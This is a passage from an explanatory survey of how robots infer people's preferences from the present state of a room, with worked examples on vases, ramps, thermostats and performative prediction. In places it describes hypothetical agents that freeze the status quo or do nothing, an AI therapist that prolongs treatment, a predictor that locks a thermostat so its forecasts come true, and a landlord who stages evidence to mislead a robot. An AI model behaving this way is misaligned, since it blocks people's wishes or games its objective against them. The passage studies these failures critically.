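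Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when two rewards conflict, at least one of them is confidently wrong, so the robot should keep a range of possible rewards. It should also be wary of actions that would make any of these rewards harder to achieve later. They measure this by comparing each action with a no-op:

Impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Q_r(s, no-op) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

Q_r is the value of an action if r is the true reward. Moving the newspapers to a drawer has little impact because the robot can easily put them back, while breaking the vase has a large impact because nobody can undo it. A robot that subtracted this penalty could therefore clear the papers and leave the vase alone, which was not possible with any choice of λ.

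But the robot would also hesitate if Alice asked it to throw the newspapers away. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to stop when this happens and find out more. In their simulated kitchen, one reward favoured cake and the other toast. Both recipes began with dough, so the robot was supposed to make the dough and then wait. The methods that best balanced the two rewards sometimes led the robot to do nothing at all.

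### Separating tasks from frame conditions

Some of what the robot infers from s0 concerns errands Alice was running, such as going to the black door, and some concerns frame conditions, such as keeping vases intact. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting θ_Alice into θ_task and θ_frame. The robot would drop Alice's errands and pursue

θ_final = θ_frame + λ·θ_spec

In the newspaper example, the split helps if the 4 units for the papers come from θ_task, perhaps because Alice was reading them. Without those units, clearing the papers totals +3 at λ = 3, while breaking the vase stays at −1. If the robot has instead classed the papers' position as a frame condition, the split changes nothing, because it removes Alice's old errands but doesn't identify which frame conditions she now wants to change.

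The robot also needs to distinguish the two parts. Shah and colleagues propose treating the environment as the work of one person with several subgoals, or of several people with different goals. Whatever stays the same across the goals belongs to θ_frame. But a single state seldom shows which parts of a room came from which goal.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, apply a similar idea to recordings of experts at work. They look for highly rewarding actions that the expert could have taken but did not, and use these to infer rules that hold across tasks. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. This approach tends to produce rules that forbid everything the expert didn't do. They reduce the problem by using demonstrations of many different tasks, and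 their method worked in simulations, but a robot that sees only s0 doesn't have such varied demonstrations to learn from.

### Asking Alice

Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot tell Alice when the two rewards conflict and ask what she wants. If it asked about the newspapers and the vase separately, her answers would resolve the conflict whatever the value of λ.

Nearly every chore departs from s0, so a robot that asked about every conflict would ask almost constantly. Researchers have looked for ways to ask fewer questions. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot has to move a cup to a place that only the person knows. It keeps a probability for each possible goal and tries to ask as few questions as it can, choosing ones that help it earn more reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that questions should be relevant and timely, so a robot baking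 a cake shouldn't interrupt to ask what colour Alice wants her walls.

Alice may also find some questions hard to answer. Many systems ask the question whose answer they can least predict, which can mean offering two options that the person can barely tell apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, instead choose the questions they expect to teach the robot the most, given how well the person can answer. In their simulations and user study, the questions were easier and the robot learned the reward faster.

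A robot that asks only about conflicts will miss some of the most important cases. In the test with the far-away vase, the inferred reward did not conflict with the shortest route to the door, so the robot would have broken the vase without asking.

### Treating the inferred reward as a prior

The remaining proposal treats Alice's instruction as further evidence about a single reward. Its formal setting is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as follows. The game begins with a state and a set of reward weights θ. Both players know how probable each θ was at the start, but only the person sees the actual θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Their aim is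 to maximize

J = E[Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

where E is the expected value, R is the shared reward, a^H and a^R are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The robot earns whatever the person earns, so it has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to teach it.

In his dissertation, Shah proposes using the present state to form the robot's initial belief in such a game, which it then updates as it interacts with the person:

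p(θ | s0, instruction) ∝ p(instruction | θ, s0) · p(s0 | θ) · p(θ)

Suppose s0 makes the robot 90% sure that Alice wants the newspapers on the table and 90% sure that she wants the vase intact. She then asks it to clear the papers. The robot assumes that somebody who wanted the papers gone would say this half the time, and somebody who wanted them to stay would say it by mistake 1% of the time. The probability that she wants them gone rises from 10% to

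(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

If the request is equally likely whether or not Alice cares about the vase, the probability that she wants it intact stays at 90%. The robot can now clear the papers without breaking the vase.

The result depends on what the robot assumes about how people give instructions. If it assumes that somebody who cared about the vase would have mentioned it half the time, Alice's silence lowers the probability that she cares from 90% to 82%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's belief after a person acts depends on the person's entire policy, because the policy determines how probable that action was. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), robots helped people who were still learning what was good for them, and a robot that wrongly assumed these people were nearly optimal could leave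 them worse off than no help at all.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that planning for both players reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, but that problem has a hidden state for every combination of world state and possible reward. With 1,000 world states and 100 possible rewards, there are already 100,000 hidden states.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a world based on Minecraft. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, and only the player knows which one to build. When they trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it learned to build little or nothing. Early in training, most of its attempts to place or break a block were wrong and lost reward. An assistant can therefore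 become passive because acting on a poor guess earns less reward than waiting, even if it has no bias towards s0.

AssistanceZero learns to predict the house and the player's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated player, it built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's average number of actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. It also responded to corrections. In one game it had built the walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. But the assistant learned from what the player did during the game, so the experiment does not test a prior inferred from a room somebody already arranged.

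Such a prior can still entrench the status quo if it is too confident. Suppose the robot overestimates how long Alice has lived with the newspapers and begins 99.9% sure that she wants them on the table. After the same request, the probability that she wants them gone is only about 5%, so the robot concludes that she misspoke and leaves them there. If it accepted only the reward for s0, it would begin completely certain, and no instruction could change that belief.

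## When the present state is poor evidence of what people want

An agent that infers people's preferences from the present state, s0, needs to know why people left things that way. If its model leaves out the real reason, the agent will usually conclude that people like an arrangement they could not change or had not got round to changing.

Suppose an agent helps to run a public library that has steps at the entrance and no ramp. It starts with even odds on whether anybody wants one. If nobody does, there will certainly be no ramp. If people do want one, the probability that there is still no ramp depends on how hard ramps are to build. An agent that assumes they are easy to build puts this probability at 0.1, so the probability that nobody wants a ramp becomes

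(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

An agent that knows what ramps cost puts the same probability at 0.9, and its answer is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

The second agent correctly learns almost nothing from the missing ramp, because a library that could not afford a ramp would lack one whether or not people wanted it.

The difference can decide whether the library gets a ramp. If a ramp is worth 10 units when people want it and wastes 2 units when they don't, building one has an expected value of −0.9 for the first agent and +3.7 for the second. The first agent will advise against it, and the next agent to inspect the library will find the same steps. More evidence of the same kind makes the first agent's error worse. After seeing two such buildings used by the same people, the first agent is 99% sure that nobody wants ramps, while the second is 55% sure.

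The first agent is wrong about what people were able to do. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer preferences from people's journeys, notes that choices reveal what people value only relative to the options and information they had. If a model omits a constraint, the constraint's effects can appear as preferences in the learned reward. For example, someone who takes the bus because she cannot afford a car will seem to prefer the bus if the model leaves out her budget.

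### Ignorance, coordination and lack of time

People may also fail to change something because they don't know they can. Suppose a grant would pay for the library's ramp, but nobody there has heard of it. RLSP uses the same dynamics to describe the world and to simulate Alice's choices, so it assumes she knows what the robot knows. An agent that has read about the grant would therefore treat the ramp as free and go back to a probability near 0.1, which is a worse conclusion than it would have drawn if it had never heard of the grant.

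RLSP also assumes that one person shaped the environment, which fails when people cannot coordinate. Suppose a ramp for a block of ten flats would cost £1,000 and be worth £200 to each household. Together the households would gain a net £1,000, but any household that paid alone would lose £800, so without a way to share the bill nobody builds it. An agent that treats the block as a single person infers from the missing ramp that it is worth less than £1,000. In fact, each household is doing the best it can given what the others do, which economists call an equilibrium, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists equilibrium conditions among the things a learned reward can absorb.

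Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A model that covers only the room leaves out everything else that takes up his time. Suppose Bob would tidy the room on half of his free evenings if he wanted it tidy, and never if he liked the mess. In the past two weeks he had one free evening, and he didn't tidy. Starting from even odds, a robot that accounts for his schedule would be 67% sure that he likes the mess, while one that assumes he was free on all 14 evenings would be more than 99.99% sure.

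Correcting the model only removes the false conclusion. A robot that knows Bob was busy still has little idea how clean he would like his room to be. Lindner and colleagues accept that the state of the world cannot completely replace other ways of telling an agent what to do.

### Dust and air

Some features of the present state came about without anyone choosing them. Suppose a robot can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but does not know that dust settles by itself. In its model, a clean vase stays clean until somebody dirties it, so the robot concludes that Alice made the vase dusty. It infers that she wants it that way and may refuse to wipe it. This inference is wrong because it assumes that the robot knows the environment's dynamics, and here it does not.

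An agent that knows nothing about the environment's dynamics could still look for patterns in the current state, s0, and try to preserve them. This might protect vases in a house where all of them are intact. But most cliffs have no warning signs, so the same agent might stop people from putting one up.

RLSP can also make the opposite error and miss a preference that people do have. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but have despite their actions, not because of them. RLSP looks for preferences that would explain people's actions, so it would not infer this one. It might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, since they keep adding it. The error comes from assuming that a good state must result from human effort. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable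 systems. A bias towards s0 would not reliably help either, because an agent that puts no weight on oxygen has no reason to protect it when a task would use it up.

### Moving boxes and the confusion of means with ends

Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of boxes. RLSP treats s0 as the last state of her plan, so it may infer that she likes having boxes there. A robot that acted on this inference would leave them there or, worse, stop her from taking them away.

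The mistake arises because RLSP's calculation sets the value of everything after s0 to zero, so the boxes get no value from what they allow Alice to do tomorrow. RLSP can then explain her packing only by treating the boxes as valuable in themselves. Shah and colleagues warn that people often make long plans, and that an agent that sees only part of one may infer a bad reward, but they did not know how serious the problem would be.

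In general terms, the robot has confused reward with value. The reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes what is likely to follow. Alice's boxes have a low reward and a high value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define a confused reward r̂ as a mixture of the two:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the true reward, V is the value, and β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. The constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point.

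A three-state world, which can be described as a house move, shows how much harm a small β can do. For Alice, an ordinary step is worth 0, a step among the boxes is worth −1, and the step that takes her to a better home is worth 100, after which ordinary life resumes. If she tries to arrange a move, she has a 1% chance at each step of reaching the packing stage. Once she has packed, she can leave at the next step or stay among the boxes.

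A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 units, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest possible average. Staying among the boxes forever yields the lowest, −1 per step. Suppose the agent's reward gives 5 units for a step among the boxes instead of −1. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns only 105 units in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent will therefore keep Alice among her boxes permanently. Any reward above 1 unit for the boxes would have the same effect.

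Marklund and colleagues prove that in this world, for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, an agent that maximises r̂ will always end up with −1 if the final reward is large enough and the chance of reaching it small enough. They also show how the confusion arises in a common method of learning rewards from people's comparisons of short clips. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the program assumes they are judging only what happened during the clip. With one-step clips and unlimited data, the reward it learns equals the value, apart from a constant.

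The danger arises only if high-reward states are hard to revisit and the environment also has promising but unpleasant states where an agent can easily remain. An agent that starts work in the middle of somebody's plan is already in one of these unpleasant states, and it can often stay there by doing nothing.

Some evidence comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key needed to finish the level. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then build up to longer periods. If the AI learned to value each short success, and a cured patient would stop coming, it might keep asking for one minute indefinitely.

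However, the theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that a real learned reward would be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem shows that a small error can be disastrous, but not how often that will happen.

One remedy is to model the future explicitly. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns both from people's choices. A similar change would let RLSP value the boxes for what comes after the move. But Marklund and colleagues caution that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error still causes the failure.

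### Modelling ignorance and temptation

Other researchers have tried to infer what people want together with what they believe and the mistakes they make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random would predict this person's behaviour well but misjudge what she values. A robot that found a full ashtray in s0 could misjudge her values in the same way.

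Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. The model multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the effect. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Some people foresee that they will give in to temptation and plan around it, and others don't.

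Evans and colleagues applied the model to a simulated neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. In one case, a person reaches the café by a long route that bypasses a doughnut store. She may be avoiding temptation, or, if the noodle shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was shut. The model calculates the probability of each explanation.

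In another case, a person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model by Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she may have given in to temptation on the way both times she ate doughnuts. In one of their experiments, 120 people asked to explain similar routes gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation.

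The routes matter because someone who sets off towards the café and ends up with doughnuts has probably changed her mind. A robot that saw only two doughnut boxes and a salad box on her table would lack this evidence. It could use the same model of temptation, but would have to rely much more on its assumptions about how often people give in.

More recent work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that watching people for longer also has limited benefits. They consider people who are still learning and might improve in one of two ways. Either their average loss from not making the best choices shrinks towards zero, or they gradually become Boltzmann-rational. The paper proves that some algorithms can recover these people's preferences in certain settings, but that no such guarantee is possible in others.

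### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Even a complete record of what people do is consistent with many different rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a bonus for entering a state doesn't change a person's behavior if they lose an equivalent amount on leaving it. Alice would pack the same way if she enjoyed having boxes and equally disliked losing them.

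*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an even simpler reward that always fits people's behaviour perfectly. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that people take it. This implies that whatever people usually do is what they most want to do, so an agent with this reward would endorse every habit it observed.

The same work suggests that experiments could help, because people with different preferences may react differently when their circumstances change. If the library offers to build a ramp for free and its users accept, cost was probably the obstacle. The work also reports that some predictions stay the same whichever of the possible rewards is true, so an agent does not always need to find out which one is.

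Experiments do less to reveal systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R together with a planner p, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour. If π is the person's behaviour, an observer is looking for a pair such that

p(R) = π

For any reward, there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) that would produce the observed behavior. Suppose a library committee votes against a ramp every year, although it has the money. The committee may be acting sensibly because it doesn't want a ramp, it may want one and vote the wrong way every time, or it may have no preference and vote out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching another vote would not show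 which explanation is right.

Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do, does not reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. One of the simplest pairs is a perfect planner whose only goal is to do what the person does anyway. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to the program, so describing somebody who skilfully pursues a goal is about as simple as describing somebody who pursues its opposite and always fails. A realistic description is much longer because it must include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it, because nobody has formally defined a realistic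 description.

They conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from behaviour. They do not think this makes the problem hopeless. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions. But these judgements vary between cultures, and even in one person over time.

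In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider two ways of supplying the assumptions. Designers could list known human biases, but the list might leave out important ones. They could also try to learn the biases along with the preferences, as Shah and his co-authors did, but they would still have to assume some limit on the kinds of mistakes people can make.

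The assumptions an agent makes when it learns from s0 largely determine how much of the present state it will defend. If it assumes people seldom make lasting mistakes, it will treat most long-standing arrangements as wanted. If it assumes people would always want step-free entrances, it will see every missing ramp as a failure, even at a disused shed. The right assumption cannot be determined by observation, so somebody has to choose one and be able to justify it.

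### When people come to want only what they can get

An agent could avoid all of these errors and still support a bad arrangement, because the arrangement may have changed what people want. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* summarises Jon Elster's 1983 account, named "sour grapes" after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, tells himself that they are sour, and stops wanting them. On Elster's account, people do this unconsciously to escape the discomfort of wanting something they cannot have.

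In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes two criticisms of adaptive preferences. Elster objects that people have not formed these preferences autonomously. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum start from the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. On their view, somebody who has learned to be content with very little may still be badly deprived. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) considers the problem in relation to the choices open to women.

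Suppose a library has steps but no ramp, and a wheelchair user who lives nearby gave up hope of using it years ago and has since lost interest in it. The agent knows what ramps cost, so it doesn't take the lack of one as evidence that nobody wants one. It asks her, and she honestly says she doesn't want a ramp. The agent has understood her present wishes correctly, but if it leaves the entrance as it is because of her answer, it will be using a result of her exclusion to justify that exclusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises this concern about AI systems that follow people's preferences, and argues that the data these systems act on may reflect "entrenched discrimination".

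The usual reply is that overriding such wishes is paternalistic. Some theories deal with adaptation by counting only desires that meet stricter conditions. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* discusses these theories and the concern that they encourage policies that override what people actually want. It also argues that highly idealised preferences, such as those people would have if they were better informed, cannot guide a planner in practice.

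This reply is strong against an agent that claims to know what the woman would really want. If the agent can dismiss her "no" as an adaptation, it can dismiss any answer that contradicts it, so nothing she says could correct it. People sometimes decide for good reasons to want less, and the agent may not be able to tell such a decision from sour grapes.

Her reply is a poor reason to leave the steps alone, though it is a good reason not to make her visit the library or attend a reading group. A ramp would give her an option without overriding her wishes, although it would cost money that the library could spend on something else. The agent could suggest a trial, perhaps with a borrowed ramp, and see whether her interest returns. According to the same page, Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein look to democratic deliberation to deal with adaptation. That approach would leave the decision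 about the ramp to public discussion instead of the agent's theory of what she wants.

A trial would not completely settle the matter, because if she starts visiting the library, she may have recovered an old wish or formed a new one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences, as well as reveal them, through their interactions with AI systems. A system judged only by whether it satisfies the wishes people express could therefore succeed by changing what they want. An agent that maintains s0 could do this without intending to. If it keeps the steps for another ten years, more people will have stopped thinking about the library, and fewer people will say they want a ramp when the agent asks again.

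## Whose preferences the present state records

In RLSP, Shah and colleagues treat the present state, s0, as the work of one person, Alice. In most homes and workplaces, several people with different preferences have shaped the surroundings. RLSP still returns a single set of reward weights, which mostly reflect the preferences of whoever was able to change things.

### One dial and ten residents

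Ten people share a house with one thermostat, and one of them has the only key to the cupboard where it hangs. She wants 18 degrees and the other nine want 22. A new robot that manages the heating finds the dial at 18, infers that the household prefers 18, and keeps it there. The average of the ten wishes is

(18 + 9 × 22) / 10 = 21.6

The robot would still see the dial at 18 if 99 residents were cold instead of nine. It would also see 18 if the nine hated the cold far more than the keyholder dislikes the heat, because none of them can change the setting.

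Leaving the cupboard unlocked doesn't make the dial a fair record either, because the dial then shows the wish of whoever touched it last. Suppose the resident who wants 18 is retired and turns the dial down 30 times a week, while each of the nine others turns it up once a week. If the robot arrives at a random moment, the probability that she touched the dial last is 30/39, or 77%. The robot might infer that she cares more than the others, and she may, but she also has more chances to turn the dial because she is the only one at home during the day.

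The other nine may leave traces elsewhere, such as electric heaters in their bedrooms. A robot that assumes a single Alice has trouble explaining why she turns the heating down and then runs nine heaters, and it may decide that she likes heaters. If it allows for several people, it can consider the better explanation that the people in those rooms are cold and cannot reach the dial.

### When the robot knows who held the dial

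Suppose the robot begins with even odds that the nine want 18 or 22. If it treats the household as one person, who leaves the dial at her preferred setting 90% of the time and at the other setting 10% of the time, the probability that the household wants 18 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If it knows that only one resident has a key, the dial would be equally likely to read 18 whatever the other nine wanted. Writing q for that probability, the robot calculates

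0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5q) = 0.5

The agent is now 90% sure of what the keyholder wants but has learned nothing about what the other housemates want. It might learn a little if housemates tend to have similar tastes, but otherwise it has to look for other evidence or ask.

Even if all ten residents answer honestly, the robot still has to choose a temperature, and the choice depends on how it weighs them.

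| Rule | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Take the average wish | 21.6 |
| Take the middle wish (the median) | 22 |
| Make the largest gap between anybody's wish and the setting as small as possible | 20 |
| Take an average in which the keyholder counts 20 times as much, because heat makes her ill | 19.2 |
| Let whoever pays for the heating decide, if the keyholder pays | 18 |

People could agree on every fact about the residents and still disagree about which rule is right, so watching the house for longer would not settle the question.

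Some of the rules also give people a reason to lie. If the robot takes the average, one of the nine can claim to want 26 and raise the result from 21.6 to exactly 22. If the robot takes the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating, but the median doesn't reflect how strongly anybody feels, so it would stay at 22 even if 22 made the keyholder ill.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to building AI systems that satisfy people's combined preferences, partly because this gives people an incentive to misreport what they prefer. They also argue that combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is acceptable. They would rather have the people concerned negotiate the standards each system should follow in its role. In the house, the residents might agree on 21 degrees in the evening and 18 at night, and the robot would follow the agreement.

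A negotiation can still favour the powerful. If the keyholder owns the house and can evict the other residents, they may accept 19 without complaint. Some may have stopped wanting a warmer house after years at 18. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship that warns against taking preferences at face value under such inequality. But the residents can at least see who attended the meeting and challenge its decision, which they cannot do when the robot silently infers a preference from the dial.

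### Arranging the evidence beforehand

Someone who knows that a robot will infer people's preferences from the environment can arrange it first. Suppose a landlord lets a house with a robot that controls the temperature. To keep his heating bills down, he turns the dial to 17°C and switches the robot on just before the tenants arrive.

A landlord could mislead RLSP with almost no effort by turning the thermostat to 17 just before the robot observes the house. RLSP infers preferences from a single state, in which a dial turned a minute ago looks the same as one that has been at 17 all winter. The robot would therefore treat the landlord's last-minute change as the result of a long period of living in the house.

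Other features are harder to fake. Wearing a path into a carpet takes months, and moving a kitchen is expensive. Whether faking them is worthwhile depends on how long the robot will act on what it infers. If a colder house saves the landlord £1 a day and the robot stays for three years, he gains about £1,100. He would still profit if he had to leave the house empty for a fortnight, losing £560 in rent, to make the evidence convincing.

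A designer could make the robot rely more on features that are expensive to change. This would defeat the trick with the dial, but it would also give more influence to people with money, such as a landlord who can afford to move the kitchen when the tenants probably can't.

Some parts of the house change more slowly than others, so a mismatch between them can reveal recent tampering. If the dial reads 17 but the walls are still at 21 degrees, somebody has just turned the dial down. The thermostat's log, old energy bills and the previous tenants could also show that 17 was not the usual setting. The landlord could defeat some of these checks by turning the dial down earlier, but that would cost him more.

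None of the checks would reveal the landlord's motive. A woman who arranges her kitchen to teach a new robot where things go is also shaping the evidence it learns from, and she should do this in an assistance game, where the robot shares her reward. The landlord's case is worse because other people, who had no part in teaching the robot, have to live with what it learns.

The weakness follows from how RLSP works, but the published tests of RLSP and Deep RLSP did not demonstrate it, because no one in those tests arranged a state to mislead the robot.

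There is better evidence that people and institutions adapt to other systems that measure them. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives the example of hospitals, which may change how they care for patients to improve their scores, possibly at the expense of patients' health. Scoring a hospital is only analogous to a robot observing the state of a room, but in both cases somebody gains by changing what the system measures.

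### When one robot prepares the next one's evidence

The evidence can also mislead when nobody intends it to. Suppose a robot finds that a thermostat has been at 18 for 30 days. It starts with even odds on whether the residents want 18 or something warmer. If they want 18, they will leave the dial alone, and if they want more, there is a 5% chance each day that one of them will turn it up. The probability that they want 18 is then

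1 / (1 + 0.95^30) = 0.82

The robot keeps the house at 18 for another 60 days, correcting any change. A second robot then replaces it and sees a setting that has lasted 90 days. It assumes that the residents were in control for the whole period and calculates

1 / (1 + 0.95^90) = 0.99

The replacement robot can learn nothing about the residents from the last 60 days, because the first robot would have kept the house at 18 whatever they wanted. The correct figure is therefore still 82%. Counting those days as evidence is the same error as overestimating T, the length of time people have been acting, except that here a robot was acting during the extra time. The error makes the setting harder to change with each replacement, since each new robot needs stronger evidence from the residents to change it.

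A log of who or what set the dial would prevent the mistake. The second robot could ignore the 60 days or, better, use the log to count how often residents tried to turn the heating up. Without a log, it would have to infer the first robot's influence from the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the similar problem of detecting when a program's predictions have changed the stream of data they are based on.

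### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it changes the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. If a video site predicts that a user will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

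Economists debated the problem long before machine learning existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely published forecast would alter the economy it described, and he concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of publication. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when somebody publishes the forecast ŷ, and R has no sudden jumps, there is at least one forecast for which

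ŷ = R(ŷ)

Perdomo and co-authors brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once people are using a model with parameters θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. A model θ_PS is at a stable point if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

θ_PS = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

At a stable point, new data give the designer no reason to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A different model might have a smaller error on the data *it* would produce, but nobody would find that out from the data at hand.

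A thermostat shows how little a stable point may reveal about what people want. Suppose a program sets the temperature each month to the average setting recorded in the month before. Residents override it a tenth of the time, always choosing 22, so if the program chooses p, the recorded average is

0.9p + 0.1 × 22

The program starts at 18, moves to 18.4 and then 18.76, and comes within one degree of 22 after 14 months. The only stable point is 22. But if only the one resident who wants 18 can override the program, the stable point is 18, and a program that started at 22 would gradually move down to it. If nobody can override it, every temperature is a stable point, because the program's only data are its own choices.

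Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ describes how sharply the error curves around its lowest point, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the error. In the thermostat example, if the program minimises half the squared error, both γ and β are 1. When residents override it a tenth of the time, ε is 0.9, so the condition holds and the distance to the stable point shrinks by a tenth each month. When nobody can override it, ε is 1 and the condition fails. The theorem applies equally well when the keyholder alone controls the dial, since it guarantees that the program will settle down but says nothing about whose wishes it will settle on.

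A program can also reduce its prediction error by changing the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or pushing the data towards something easier to predict. A program that has to predict a thermostat setting could learn the residents' habits, or it could lock the dial at 18 and be right every time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with the power of digital platforms and review a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions.

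Checking a prediction against the outcome it causes may not reveal that the prediction is bad. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can pass a very demanding test of accuracy on the outcomes it brings about and still have the largest possible average error. For example, suppose a program announces the probability p that the heating will be on tonight, and residents turn it on with that probability. Every announcement is then correct on average, but the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%.

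*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes only that the data respond smoothly to the model, whereas other approaches model what people gain by adapting. Those approaches better fit deliberate shaping, such as by the landlord, who has a reason to turn the dial down.

The comparison with robots is also limited because, in the basic theory, using the same model again always produces the same data, regardless of history. A second robot that finds a setting held for 90 days is in a different position from one that finds it held for 30, even if both run the same program. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews later research, including work on reinforcement learning in environments that shift gradually, which is closer to the situation in the house.

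### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar loop between people and large language models. It studies what happens when a model learns from people it has already influenced and treats what they tell it as new evidence. This loop involves beliefs passed between people and models, rather than rewards that a robot infers from its physical surroundings.

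"The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm" suggests that models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from the users. Eventually the population may become locked in to false beliefs, meaning that these beliefs dominate and opposing evidence hardly changes them.

#### The model

In one mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI system estimate an unknown number. At each step, every user makes a noisy private measurement. The AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, which the users combine with their own measurements. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ1, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2.

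The users treat the AI as an independent source, although its announcement already contains their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count it again when it comes back. A round trip multiplies the weight of the old evidence by

(N − 1)λ1λ2

If the number of users multiplied by the two weights, λ1 and λ2, is less than 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements lead everybody to the right answer. If the product is greater than 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while private measurements accumulate at a steady rate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product is exactly 1 when both weights are 0.1. Raising both to 0.11 gives 1.21 and lock-in, while lowering both to 0.09 gives 0.81 and the right answer.

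Large groups do not always cross the threshold for lock-in, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions. Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking also works against lock-in, as do abilities that language models gain from sources other than people.

The second robot in the house makes the same kind of mistake as these users. It treats 60 days of the first robot's work as independent evidence of what the residents want, although the first robot was acting on the residents' earlier behaviour.

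#### The simulations

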